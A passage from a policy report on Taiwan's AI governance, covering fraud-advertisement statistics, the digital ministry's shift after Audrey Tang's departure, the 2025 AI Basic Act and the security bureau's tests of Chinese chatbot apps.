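- *The police.* In the second quarter of 2024 they asked Meta to remove 46,517 investment scam advertisements and Google 1,466, according to Taiwan's National Police Agency's *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告 國內知名人士重複遭冒用* (2024). A year later Meta removed 26,074 and Google 418, as the Taipei Times reported. The combined total fell by about 45 per cent.
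- *The financial regulator.* Its count of scam advertisements on Meta and Google rose by 7.1 per cent in the first five months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, to 23,330, according to the Financial Supervisory Commission.

Like the ministry's count, these counts depend on how hard people look, and better reporting could explain the regulator's increase. The three sets of figures make it likely that impersonation advertisements fell sharply, but they do not support Tang's statement that deepfake scams have vanished from social media. In July 2025 the police still considered fake celebrity endorsements common.

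The Act probably contributed to the fall, since platforms could be fined heavily under it from the autumn of 2024. Identity checks may have contributed less to the early fall than Tang implies. When Taiwanese officials visited Meta in Boston that November, the company agreed to verify new advertisers and, gradually, its existing ones, but two months later the ministry's count was already down by 98 per cent. Faster removals, the ministry's own scanning and public reports to its anti-fraud app are a more likely explanation. By June 2025, 28 people had sent most of those reports.

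### Fraud since the Act

Investment fraud fell for a time. The government's anti-fraud command centre recorded 90 cases a day in March 2025, down from 186 in December, according to TVBS News. The Taipei Times reported that Gogolook, which makes the caller-identification app Whoscall, counted about 25 million scam calls and texts in 2025, 37 per cent fewer than the year before. Nearly 80 per cent of the fraudulent texts were loan scams, which an advertising law does little to stop. These figures count cases and messages and don't measure how much money people lost, which matters more to victims.

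Scams have also continued. Meta said it had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, or about 380,000 a month, according to the Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* (2026). The Global Anti-Scam Alliance reported in *Taiwan Faces Unprecedented Scam Crisis with Alarming Frequency and Detection Delays* (2025) that 37 per cent of Taiwanese adults wanted punishments as severe as life imprisonment or death for major scams.

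Critics have mostly thought the government too lenient with platforms. A Taipei Times editorial complained in July 2024 that fraudulent advertisements kept appearing on Facebook after Meta had pledged to stop them. Police said that month that advertisements they had reported soon returned with nearly the same content. Control Yuan investigators, who had reviewed the changes up to May 2024, thought that administration was the weak point and that agencies should do more to stop scams at their source. Others may worry more about the Act's reach, since the government has also used it against a Chinese platform.

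Parliament amended the Act in January 2026. The minister of the interior had said that the changes would increase penalties and speed up proceedings (Chung, 2025, *Legislators approve amendments to Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act*). The amendments rewrote twelve articles, including those on banks' duties towards suspicious accounts, but not Articles 27, 30 and 31, on which the advertising rules rest.

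## The digital ministry after the 2024 change of government

Audrey Tang, the minister who had convened the assembly, left the cabinet before parliament passed the fraud law in July 2024. Lai Ching-te had succeeded Tsai Ing-wen as president on 20 May. Both belong to the Democratic Progressive Party, which stayed in power but had lost its majority in parliament. Tang became an ambassador-at-large, a position that lets Tang speak for Taiwan abroad but not give orders to civil servants. Huang Yen-nun, a computer scientist from Academia Sinica, took over the digital ministry, and Lin Yi-jing, who had been a deputy minister, later replaced him.

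Tang had led the ministry since its founding, so it was hard to tell how much of its interest in public participation came from the institution and how much from the minister. Events since May 2024 make this easier to judge.

### Two speakers in Boston

Tang and Lin spoke at the same conference in Boston in November 2024, when Lin was still deputy minister. Tang presented Polis and the assembly on false information as examples of how AI can help divided groups find agreement. Lin, who had worked in AI for 30 years, talked about the race with China. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' record of the speech, he said that if the United States paused its development of AI, China would quickly catch up and threaten the future of democracies. He added that an AI system's values depend on its training data. Since the United States builds advanced systems and Taiwan makes the chips for them,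 he thought the two could make sure that AI learned democratic values.

Tang was describing democratic input into AI, while Lin was arguing for AI that comes from democracies. Lin thought the contest was really between the United States, China and AI itself, and he worried that AI had no checks and balances. But he gave the public no role in his account of how democracies would win.

The ministry's priorities since then have been closer to Lin's speech than to Tang's. In an October 2025 foreword to a ministry report, the minister named four: developing the AI industry, strengthening cybersecurity, fighting fraud and building digital government. In September 2026 Lin went to Washington to discuss AI and cybersecurity with officials, think tanks and large technology companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026).

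### Two departments with new names

A Ministry of Digital Affairs plan of September 2022 listed six departments, including Democracy Network and Plural Innovation. Tang said the ministry had a Democracy Network department "instead of department for international cooperation" because it also wanted to work with people in autocracies who were campaigning for things like a free press. Plural Innovation was meant to help civil society build AI systems that brought people of different ideologies together.

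By March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs had dropped both names. Its *數位發展部人權工作小組第2屆委員名冊* (2026), a list of the members of its human rights working group, includes the directors of a Digital International department and a Data Innovation department. On its English website, the ministry calls the first department International Cooperation, the name Tang had avoided.

The work may not have changed with the name, and some of it was never about deliberation. In June 2024, a month after Tang left, three officials described Democracy Network as a laboratory for digital democracy of a kind few governments have. But *2024公民科技動能推升研討會* (張, 廖 and 劉, 2024), their report on a trip to London, gives the most space to a website for sharing knowledge about building government IT systems, a library of public code and a digital wallet for official credentials. These are useful, and citizens can contribute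 to some of them, but they don't give the public a say over policy.

The change at Plural Innovation looks larger. Its old web pages now carry the Taiwan AI Training Corpus, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs describes as a project that brings together government agencies. Tang had wanted the department to bring together citizens who disagreed. It was set up with democratic input in mind, but much of its work is now for democratic provenance.

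### Where the money goes

The ministry's budget has grown quickly. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數位發展部主管116年度施政及預算重點說明*, its budget proposal for 2027, gives these figures in billions of New Taiwan dollars:

| | Spent in 2025 | Budget for 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration for Digital Industries | 2.54 | 5.93 | 6.56 |
| Administration for Cyber Security | 0.74 | 1.52 | 1.65 |
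| The ministry's own departments | 2.33 | 2.95 | 3.88 |
| Total | 5.61 | 10.40 | 12.09 |

The 2027 request is about US$400 million. The first column shows what the ministry spent and the others what it planned to spend, so they are not quite comparable. The opposition majority in parliament also cut the central government's 2025 budget, so part of the rise may be a recovery from that cut, and parliament could cut the 2027 request too. The comparison between 2026 and 2027 is more reliable. Of the NT$1.68 billion increase between those years, NT$788 million is for communications that would survive a disaster or an attack, mainly a government network using low-orbit satellites, and NT$627 million is for industry.

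Industrial programmes account for more than half of the total. The largest item, NT$2.26 billion, includes funding to help software companies build AI products and to develop low-carbon computing centres. The ministry also wants NT$1.52 billion for smart cities and similar projects, and NT$550 million for spreading AI through other industries, part of a four-year programme worth NT$2.14 billion.

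The government also has a plan for ten major AI infrastructure projects, which several ministries share. Lin linked the plan to national security at a parliamentary hearing in April 2026 on damage to undersea cables. *MODA calls for reinforced undersea cables* (Chung, 2026) reports that he told legislators the plan would make key sectors more resilient. This argument is easy to make on an island that depends on cables to connect to the rest of the world, and it allows the government to justify industrial spending as defence spending.

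For 2027, the ministry has requested NT$27.7 million for civic technology, meaning software that citizens build for public purposes. That is the same amount as in 2026 and 0.23 per cent of the ministry's total request. The ministry also wants NT$30.4 million for the domestic and international versions of the Presidential Hackathon, a contest in which officials and citizens propose ways to improve public services. Both versions would get more than in 2026. Together, the three items make up less than 0.5 per cent of the total request.

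These figures are not proof that the ministry cares less about participation, because an assembly costs less than a satellite network. It needs text messages, a briefing and a day of people's time. Still, the civic technology budget stayed flat while the ministry's total rose by 16 per cent.

### President Lai's programme for civic technology

For his own participation policy, Lai promised a programme of "testing grounds" in which volunteers and local governments would try out civic technology together. The ministry had already run a similar trial in 2023, which produced a digital tool for Tainan's health workers to use against dengue fever. Officials showed the tool to Nesta, a British innovation charity, which thought it might become useful elsewhere as climate change spread the disease.

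In 2025 the ministry matched volunteer teams with the governments of Taoyuan, Kaohsiung, Tainan and Taitung. The teams worked on early help for young children with developmental problems, local sport, collecting information after disasters, and fire-safety inspections. They also helped the local governments test whether each idea would work. In 2027 the ministry plans to run cross-border trials that focus on disasters.

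A programme like this lets the public help make something, which is valuable but has little to do with democratic input as defined here. The volunteers choose how to build a tool for fire inspectors, but they are not asked whether inspectors should use AI or what should happen when it gets something wrong. A city government also has more reason to welcome people who bring it free software than people who bring it demands.

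The officials who travelled to London wrote that however much an agency widened participation, it was hard to ensure that participants' views were adopted, because the agency still made the final decision. They recommended including digital collaboration in Taiwan's open government plan for 2025 to 2028, with equal power for everyone involved. They also complained that the ministry had no means of making other agencies follow its digital policies, and envied a British government office that could review any sizeable digital project before the money was spent. So even if an assembly had persuaded the digital ministry, the ministry might not have been able to do what the assembly wanted.

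### An assembly for every category of risk

Tang is much more optimistic about what has happened since. In 2026 Tang said that the ministry had held an assembly on the public sector's use of AI as well as the one on false information, and that "now they do this for every category of AI risk". According to Tang, the ministry brings in people harmed by AI systems in each category, and together they draw up a "social licence", the conditions on which the public will accept the technology.

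If this is right, Taiwan has gone further than any other case in this report, because the public would have a say in each type of risk as the government defines it. The digital ministry is responsible for classifying risks under the new AI law, so it would be well placed to organise such assemblies. But Tang did not name any of the later assemblies or give their dates, participant numbers or results.

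The ministry's records don't support the claim. Under "Alignment Assemblies", the menu on the Ministry of Digital Affairs website lists two exercises, the workshops of 2023 and the assembly of March 2024. The menu contains the departments' new names, so the ministry has updated it since Tang left. The ministry's budget proposal has 17 pages on past achievements, mostly from 2025, which include a contest for 24 teams but no assembly.

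The assembly on public-sector AI is also hard to identify. Tang placed it before May 2024, but the closest match in the ministry's records is the discussion of the government's internal use of AI, which took place at one table in each of the 2023 workshops. If Tang meant these tables, calling them an assembly is an overstatement.

These records may leave out some assemblies. Other ministries could have held them, since many of the risks fall under regulators of health, finance or transport, or they could have taken place in 2026. But the digital ministry's budget gives little sign that it is expanding the assemblies. The ministry requests NT$19 million for AI governance and risk management in 2027, NT$1.3 million less than in 2026, and a growing series of assemblies on AI risks would probably be funded under that heading.

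In 2025, by its own account, the ministry consulted experts on how to deal with software that copies web pages and with the labelling of AI-generated images. It held two seminars and three interviews with specialists, and commissioned legal research. It had already asked the public about labelling, and large majorities of participants supported it in both 2023 and 2024. Officials may have treated those results as settled and asked the experts only how to carry them out, which would be a sensible use of an assembly, but the ministry mentions only the experts in its summary.

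Recruiting people whom AI has harmed would also be a change from the 2024 assembly, which drew its invitations at random. Someone whose bank account was frozen by faulty fraud-detection software will know things about the software that a random sample would not, and has a stronger claim to be heard. But the organisers would have to decide who counts as harmed, which would give them more control over the result. They would also have to include people who benefit from the software, such as customers whose savings it protected. A mixed group might work best, with some seats for those affected and the rest filled at random.

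### Whether participation needed a champion

This record may show that participation has become routine. The channels that most people use were never part of the digital ministry. The National Development Council, the government's planning agency, set up Join in 2015 and has been responsible for a national plan for open government since 2021. According to 張 and colleagues, the cabinet's network of participation officers began gradually replacing vTaiwan in 2017, five years before the digital ministry existed.

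The Ministry of Digital Affairs has also kept some of its habits of consulting outsiders. It held 21 events, including workshops and seminars, to explain its digital wallet and collect opinions on it, and says it used those opinions in the design. According to the ministry's updated list, its human rights working group has five outside members among its 13, one of whom runs the Open Culture Foundation, which supports open-source software. In the month after the change of government, officials ran a workshop in London with vTaiwan volunteers, where people from several countries voted in Polis on how to share power between governments and everyone else. The officials compared the votes with Taiwanese answers and concluded that people in Asia cared more about the government's role and expected more concrete results.

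The other reading is that deliberation depended on Tang, and that the ministry turned to industry and security after Tang left. A study the ministry commissioned gives this some support. In *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy*, Liu and Chiang (2024) interviewed nine groups in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea and found that partnerships between governments and civic technologists were "vulnerable to shifting political wills". They recommended lasting channels of communication between the two, which implies that the partnerships relied too much on personal contacts.

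The second reading can be taken too far. The ministry has promoted industry and cybersecurity since it was founded, and it held its two large exercises on AI over about 21 months under Tang. At that rate it would have held two or three more by October 2026, so the gap is real but involves only a few events. Any minister would also have had to respond to damaged cables, a wave of fraud and competition from China, and Tang might well have asked for the same satellites.

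The evidence so far supports each reading for a different kind of participation. Working with volunteers on software has become routine, backed by a president's promise and a steady budget, and so has petitioning the government through Join. Inviting a cross-section of the public to deliberate on rules for AI has not, or at least there is little record of the ministry doing so since Tang left. Such deliberation is harder for a ministry to keep up without a minister who wants it, because an assembly may recommend something officials would rather not do, while a proof of concept gives them something to show.

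## The AI Basic Act of 2025

While the digital ministry was turning towards industry and security, the government was preparing the AI Basic Act, Taiwan's first general law on AI. Parliament passed it on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. The public might have influenced it through the 2023 workshops and the 2024 assembly, whose results the digital ministry already had. vTaiwan's volunteers also planned to consult people about the bill, but that consultation does not seem to have taken place. The Act shares some points with the earlier deliberations, but most of them are also common in AI principles around the world.

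### From the science council to parliament

The idea of a basic law on AI came from legislators. Jason Hsu, who had helped create vTaiwan, and 20 colleagues proposed one in May 2019, and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP) put forward a bill in September 2022, according to Chang Chung-hsin's *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026). The government's science council announced in November 2023 that it would introduce a bill, according to Chuang and Ke's *Has Taiwan's AI Basic Act stalled again?*

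The council consulted industry, academics and other agencies and held expert meetings before it published a draft, according to the Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, which mentions no meeting with ordinary citizens. The draft came out on 15 July 2024, and the council took comments until 13 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Science and Technology Council opened consultation on basic law*. Two international organisations commented on the last day: the digital rights group Access Now, in its *Submission of initial inputs on preview of the draft* (2024), and ASIFMA (2024), an association of banks and investment firms in Asia. A comment period suits organisations like these, which have staff to read a bill clause by clause. But commenters don't have to answer one another, so the council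 learns what each of them wants and not what they could agree on.

The council sent its draft to the cabinet on 22 October 2024. President Lai had promised to make Taiwan an "AI Island", and there was interest in whether the bill would reach parliament by the end of the year. *Taiwan's AI Basic Act set for 2025* (Chuang) reports that by November legislators already had three or four versions of their own under review. On 26 February 2025 the cabinet handed the bill to the digital ministry, on the grounds that the ministry already dealt with data governance and the risks of AI.

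Parliament began public hearings in April, while the ministry was still working on the text. On 11 June two committees reviewed the legislators' bills, and members of the president's party asked for the cabinet's version by 15 July. The cabinet had not formally sent it when the committees met again on 4 August. The committees agreed on the title and three provisions and left most of the rest to negotiations between the parties, the Taipei Times reported. The cabinet sent its bill on 28 August.

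### What the opposition changed

The government lacked a majority and had to bargain over the bill, and digital ministry officials visited legislators to discuss their proposals. They lost the argument over who would be in charge. Taiwan's basic laws don't usually name a competent authority, the agency legally responsible for a statute. The cabinet's bill followed that custom, but six bills from KMT legislators named one. The KMT and the TPP voted to make the science council the authority, over the objections of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025).

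The opposition also insisted on a national strategy committee under the premier. The cabinet thought this unnecessary, since ministers could handle an emergency in their existing joint meetings, but legislators rejected this argument.

Parliament thus put the science council back in charge of the law, which the cabinet had taken from it ten months earlier. This may matter for democratic input, because the digital ministry had at least held two deliberations. The loss could be small in practice, however, because there is no record of the ministry holding an assembly on AI since Tang left.

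The opposition wanted support for developers as well as stricter rules. Article 11, which asks the government to help developers and to favour new technology when laws conflict, came from two KMT bills. Another KMT legislator proposed making the protection of intellectual property a principle of the Act, but the proposal failed.

This is democratic input in the ordinary sense, with elected parties using their votes to change a law. It is closer to what Henry Farrell means by democracy than any of the assemblies are. Its effect is also clearer, because comparing the cabinet's position with the outcome shows what legislators added.

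### The seven principles

A basic law in Taiwan sets out principles and gives agencies instructions, which they carry out through other statutes and regulations. Chang stresses that this one applies to the government and does not directly bind companies or individuals. Under Article 4 of the official text, the government must follow seven principles when it promotes AI:

- *Sustainability and well-being:* fairness, care for the environment, and training to help people adapt.
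- *Human autonomy:* respect for basic rights, cultural values and democracy, with room for human oversight.
- *Privacy and data governance:* collecting as little personal data as possible, while opening up data that is not sensitive.
- *Security and safety:* protection against attacks and failures.
- *Transparency and explainability:* appropriate disclosure or labelling of what AI produces.
- *Fairness and non-discrimination:* avoiding bias as far as possible.
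- *Accountability:* responsibility both inside organisations and towards society.

Few people would vote against any of these principles on Polis, but people disagree when two of them conflict. For instance, a regulator may need personal data on ethnicity to find out whether a lending program discriminates. The Act does not rank the principles for such cases.

### Who does what, and how the risk classification works

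The science council is the competent authority and provides the strategy committee's staff. The premier convenes the committee, which consists of scholars, representatives of industry and of civil groups concerned with AI, ministers, and heads of local governments. It sets the national guidelines for developing AI and must meet at least once a year. The digital ministry's main task is to classify risks. Ministries that regulate particular fields, such as health or transport, then write the rules for AI in those fields.

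Suppose that a hospital wants to buy software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The Act would apply as follows:

1. The digital ministry draws up a framework for classifying risks, with reference to international standards.
2. The health ministry uses the framework to write rules for AI in medicine, and helps the industry to write guidelines of its own.
3. The health ministry consults the digital ministry and decides that the software is a high-risk application.
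4. The software must then carry clear precautions or warnings.
5. The government must establish who is responsible if the software ranks a patient wrongly, and provide a means of redress, compensation or insurance.

The Act contains no penalties, so nobody can fine the supplier under it for leaving the warning off. The health ministry would have to rely on another law, perhaps one on medical devices, or ask parliament for a new one. Article 5 requires the government to prevent harms that include discrimination, misinformation and threats to national security. Agencies must restrict or ban AI that causes these harms, but only "in accordance with the law", so they too need powers from another law.

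The Act has two provisions on labels. The warning on the hospital's software is compulsory, although there is no fine for omitting it. The labelling of AI-generated content, which large majorities of participants wanted in 2023 and 2024, is one of the principles that guide the government, so a company that publishes unlabelled AI images does not break the Act.

Article 19 requires public agencies that use AI in their work to assess the risks and adopt rules or internal controls. Article 10 requires the government to publish an annual report on the results of its support for AI. Both requirements could make it easier for outsiders to find problems if agencies publish enough detail.

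### Culture, data and consultation

Under Article 13, the government must try to improve the quality and quantity of Taiwan's data for AI, so that what models learn and produce reflects the country's multicultural values and respects intellectual property. This clause is the closest the Act comes to democratic provenance, and it gives projects such as the Taiwan AI Training Corpus firmer legal backing. However, it covers only data. The Act does not require agencies to use Taiwanese models or chips, so an agency with good local data could comply while using a foreign chatbot.

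Someone will also have to decide which values count as Taiwan's. A Hakka elder, an Indigenous teacher and a Taipei publisher might each choose different texts for a training corpus. A citizens' assembly would be a reasonable way to decide how much weight to give each choice, and it could give the public a direct say in what a Taiwanese model is trained on, but the Act provides for no such process.

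The act explicitly requires agencies to consult people outside the government on only one task, developing ways to evaluate AI systems. The digital ministry and other agencies must offer tools or methods for this, which could include a test of how often a chatbot gives biased answers. Under Article 5, they must seek the views of interest groups, industry, scholars, civil-society groups and legal experts as they develop them, but they don't have to reply. Civil groups that the premier invites to sit on the strategy committee can also give their views there. Both arrangements are at level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, and ordinary citizens do not take part in either.

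### The consultation that vTaiwan planned

vTaiwan had intended to bring ordinary citizens in. In late 2023 Jia-Wei Cui, in a conversation that the Ministry of Digital Affairs transcribed, said the group's next step was to approach government agencies and hold a discussion of the law once a draft was out. It would probably use Polis and an assembly, with Talk to the City to analyse the results. The slides that Lin and colleagues presented that December include "2024 AI Basic Law" in a list of vTaiwan's topics, next to finished cases such as UberX. Anyone who saw the list could easily conclude that the consultation had happened.

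The volunteers' notes show that little came of the plan. On 17 April 2024 three of them discussed it online. The legislator Ko Ju-chun had questioned the science council about the bill, and they understood that the council would seek views from all parts of society. They thought getting vTaiwan's method adopted might be difficult but agreed to try, according to vTaiwan's *0417小松*. None of them seems to have had a contact at the council, so they listed people who might know someone there and several legislators who might help. Six days later vTaiwan (2024) recorded that the proposal had made "zero" progress because the volunteer responsible had been too busy.

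The draft appeared in July, and the comment period passed with no sign of a vTaiwan poll on it. That autumn vTaiwan's members voted to devote their first discussion meeting to a different topic, whether the central government should make online deliberation like vTaiwan's a formal part of policymaking. According to vTaiwan's record of the meeting, 56 people took part in the Polis conversation beforehand and cast 1,080 votes on 54 statements. The group held another meeting on 20 December 2024, two months after the council had sent the bill to the cabinet. It planned to use the report from that meeting at a session on AI and human rights that the Control Yuan's human rights commission was organising, according to vTaiwan's *3/31 監察院國家人權委員會分眾座談*.

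vTaiwan does not appear to have published a number of participants, a set of agreed points or a submission for the bill. It might have taken part informally, and its members could have sent comments as individuals. But there is no known result of a vTaiwan consultation to compare with the articles.

This is partly due to a lack of time and money. The 2023 pilot had funding from OpenAI and a partner in London, but the three volunteers on an evening call had neither. The volunteers also had less access to government. In 2014 a minister went to a hackathon to ask them for help, but ten years later they were looking for an introduction to the council. In *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*, an article for Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation, Cui wrote that vTaiwan was still finding it hard to rebuild its connection with the government.

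### Earlier deliberations and the articles

The older results can still be compared with the Act. Besides the 2023 workshops and the 2024 assembly, the table includes some conclusions from vTaiwan's part in the OpenAI pilot, which Cui summarised in the same article.

| What participants supported | Closest provision in the Act |
|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content (2023 poll, 2024 assembly) | Appropriate disclosure or labelling, as a principle |
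| Humans make the final judgement (2023 poll) | Room for human oversight, as a principle |
| Sensitivity to different cultures (2023 poll, pilot) | Respect for cultural values, and data that reflects them |
| Training for officials who use AI (2023 poll) | AI and ethics education in public agencies |
| Help for workers whose jobs change (2023 workshops) | Training, and help with finding work for people who lose jobs to AI |
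| Encouragement for open-source AI (pilot) | None |
| Source code and training topics open to scrutiny (pilot) | None |
| Regular public hearings (Taipei workshop) | None |
| Compulsory marks on finished works (Tainan workshop) | None |
| Heavy fines for platforms that misuse AI (2024 assembly) | None |

The Act matches the deliberations on their most general points. It has no equivalent to the measures participants requested that would have obliged a company or the government to act, such as a fine or a hearing. The Taipei workshop's question about who benefits from the labour AI saves also remains open.

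Even the matches are weak evidence of influence. The July 2024 draft already included labelling, human oversight and respect for cultural values in nearly the same words as the Act, according to a summary by BlockTempo, a cryptocurrency news site. Any influence on these points must therefore have come earlier, while the council was writing the draft. That is possible, since the council's head had attended the Tainan workshop. But Baker McKenzie (2026), an international law firm, calls the seven principles "internationally prevalent", and officials who had read a few foreign guidelines would probably have written much the same list without consulting anyone in Taiwan. A draft from before August 2023 might settle the question.

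In remarks transcribed by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang called the alignment assemblies "pivotal in shaping AI policy and risk assessment". Tang may have meant policies other than the Act. The ministry's own history of the law does not support that claim about the Act. In it, the ministry credits industry, experts, other agencies and legislators.

### What the critics got

The changes are more consistent with a written submission than with any assembly. The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese group that campaigns for the rule of law, objected to specific clauses of the 2024 draft and compared the draft to a train that could accelerate but not slow down.

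| | Draft of July 2024 | Act of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Competent authority | None | Science council |
| Regulators and the risk framework | They "may" base standards on it | They must base rules on it, as risks require |
| Deadline for revising other laws | None | Two years |
| Research and development | Exempt from rules on responsibility | Exempt until tested in real conditions or used in a product or service |
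| List of banned uses | None | None |
| Rights that individuals can claim | None | None |

Four of the foundation's objections thus match changes in the text, but the foundation may not have caused them. KMT legislators had their own reasons for wanting a competent authority, and two years is a normal deadline, as the foundation noted by citing the basic laws on communications and the ocean. Because the foundation had a bill to respond to, it could ask for specific changes in wording, such as replacing "may" with "must". The people at the 2023 workshops and the 2024 assembly gave their views before there was a public draft, and no ministry seems to have convened a cross-section of the public once there was one.

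The foundation most wanted the Act to give people rights, but did not succeed. It argued that a basic law should do this, as Taiwan's law on education does by protecting students' right to learn. The rights it proposed included a right to withdraw from an AI system and a right to a genuine alternative. It also wanted the law to ban particular uses, as the European Union's does with social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. Chang thinks the final Act's greatest defect is its failure to state what rights people have when others develop and use AI, rather than its lack of penalties.

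The case for a law without penalties is that AI changes quickly and that regulators in each field know its dangers better than parliament does. Chang groups Taiwan with Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which rely on principles, rather than with the European Union and South Korea, which can punish companies. Baker McKenzie describes the result as a balance between innovation and risk-based governance. The government takes the same view, and *The Enactment of Taiwan AI Basic Act* (Yu, Hsieh and Liu, 2026), a report on a government website, presents the Act as a way of building trustworthy AI "for safety and innovation". This approach seems reasonable if the detailed rules follow soon. Otherwise, people will have a list of principles that no court can readily enforce.

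Chang raises a more technical objection to Article 11, which requires the government to "provide" fair use of protected works to developers. He points out that officials cannot do this, because parliament and the courts decide exceptions to copyright. He also doubts that a basic law can override more specific laws, though the article's preference for new technology might suggest that it does. He gives the example of the National Central Library, which must let visitors read students' theses even if the authors object. If the library read Article 11 broadly, it might also let an AI developer copy those theses. Chang believes the Act's own principles rule this out, but the Act, which was meant to reduce uncertainty over training data, leaves the question open to argument.

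### The rules still to come

The Act's effect on companies depends on regulations that agencies must write, revise or repeal by January 2028. Until they do, a ministry that finds a gap in its laws must consult the science council and interpret those laws in line with the Act.

The risk framework, the central piece of the law, was still unfinished in the spring of 2026. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, its page on the law as it stood in April, lists the framework among the ministry's future tasks, along with evaluation tools and mechanisms for sharing data. The ministry had been studying the framework since 2025 and already ran the centre that tests AI models. According to Chang, the ministry based its evaluation system on international technical standards, an American framework for managing AI risks and European guidelines on trustworthy AI. These are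 sensible models for software that hospitals and banks will buy from abroad, and Article 16 requires the ministry to look to international standards. This guarantees ideas from abroad a place in the framework, without a similar guarantee for the views of Taiwanese citizens.

Progress on data depends on another bill, on promoting the innovative use of data, which the cabinet was still discussing when Chang wrote in early 2026. The bill would make agencies open and share more of their data. Chang worries about its definition of government data, which covers material that agencies have obtained as well as what they have written. An agency might then release a contractor's report or a photographer's pictures for anyone to train on, although it never owned the rights. The TAIDE team had been unable to use some government pages because agencies lacked the rights to the material, and the bill could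 remove that obstacle but harm the rights holders.

Tang has said that the ministry now holds an assembly for every category of AI risk, but in April 2026 it had not finished the classification that would define those categories. It may have been using provisional categories, and assemblies could be part of how it develops them, but the ministry lists no assemblies among its tasks. Deciding what counts as high risk would suit an assembly well, because it involves judging how many wrong rankings by the hospital's software are acceptable and whether a patient may insist on a human decision. The Act leaves those decisions to the health ministry and the digital ministry, which can ask the public but do not have to.

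## The restrictions on DeepSeek and other Chinese services

Taiwan began restricting Chinese AI under existing rules almost a year before the AI Basic Act took effect. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the digital ministry told government bodies not to use the company's products. That December the interior ministry blocked the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu (RedNote) for everyone in Taiwan, where it had more than three million users. The ministry acted under the 2024 fraud law, which Audrey Tang credits to that year's citizens' assembly.

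### The order to government bodies

The Ministry of Digital Affairs did not need a new law to ban DeepSeek from government agencies. Its official notice, *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, relies on principles that the cabinet adopted in 2019 to keep products that endanger national cyber security out of government. The notice applies them to DeepSeek because it is a Chinese product and may send data abroad. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products* gives the date of the order as 31 January. Premier Cho Jung-tai repeated the ban for all agencies on 3 February, according to Garcia's *All agencies prohibited from using DeepSeek* (2025).

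The order covers central and local agencies, public schools, state-owned enterprises and public venues, including those that contractors run. Ministries must also make sure that critical infrastructure operators and government-funded foundations comply. It is unclear how strict the order is. The English notice uses the word "prohibited" in its title, but its text describes a warning that advises agencies to "restrict" use, and the ministry gave no details of enforcement, the Taipei Times reported. Private citizens may still use DeepSeek.

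The main reason for the ban was the risk of data reaching China. Questions typed into DeepSeek's app go to the company's servers, and Chinese companies have to hand over user data if the authorities ask for it. However, the cabinet's guidelines already barred officials from giving confidential or personal information to any generative AI, including ChatGPT. The ban therefore mostly guards against carelessness, such as an official pasting in a whole letter to shorten it without noticing the name and address at the top. That is a sensible precaution for a government that China threatens, and it causes little inconvenience because officials can use other chatbots.

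Cho also cited possible breaches of copyright and ideological censorship in DeepSeek's training, according to Taiwan News. Copyright is a weak reason to single out a Chinese company, since authors have sued American developers over the same thing. Censorship is a better reason, and it concerns what officials read, while the ministry's notice was about information they might reveal.

The ministry banned the products before it had studied them closely. On 10 February Huang Yen-nun, then the digital minister, said the ban would continue but the ministry planned to evaluate DeepSeek, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan continues ban on DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). Banning first is defensible because a minister can lift a ban at any time, but nobody can retrieve a document once it has reached a foreign server.

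### The National Security Bureau's tests

The National Security Bureau, Taiwan's top intelligence agency, published a wider inspection on 16 November 2025, as Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) reported. The bureau had tested five Chinese chatbot apps with the police and the justice ministry's investigators. For security it used 15 indicators from the digital ministry's standard for mobile apps, which cover matters such as the permissions an app demands and the data it sends. These were the results:

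| App | Company | Indicators violated, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | Alibaba | 11 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 10 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 10 |
| Yiyan | Baidu | 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 8 |

All five apps asked for the user's location, collected screenshots and made people accept unreasonable privacy terms. DeepSeek, the only one the government had banned by name, had the fewest violations.

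The inspectors assessed the apps' answers using ten indicators from the digital ministry's AI evaluation centre. The answers described Taiwan as "a province of China" with no head of state, the Taipei Times reported. They omitted words such as "democracy" and "human rights", and did not mention the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. The inspectors also found that the models could easily produce inflammatory or defamatory text and, under certain circumstances, help someone run code on another person's computer.

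The claim about Beijing's line on Taiwan is easy to believe. Chinese regulations have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. But the published accounts contain neither the questions nor the number of times the inspectors asked them, and this makes the findings hard to interpret. Suppose that an app repeats Beijing's position in a share *p* of its answers, and that inspectors ask *n* questions. The chance that they see it at least once is

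1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An app that goes wrong on one question in twenty (*p* = 0.05) has about a 92 per cent chance of going wrong at least once in 50 questions (*n* = 50). It would thus almost certainly supply a quotation for the press, as would an app that goes wrong every time. On Taiwan's status the true rate is probably high. The rate matters more for subjects such as local history or law, where a user might not notice the slant.

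The accounts also contain no results for American apps. Many apps ask for a user's location, and without scores for ChatGPT or Gemini on the same 15 indicators, readers cannot tell how much of the problem is specific to Chinese apps. The bureau concluded that the Chinese government censors and controls the data behind the models. That is likely in this case, but a model's answers alone cannot prove it, as Academia Sinica found in 2023 when a model built by one of its own researchers named Xi Jinping as the country's leader.

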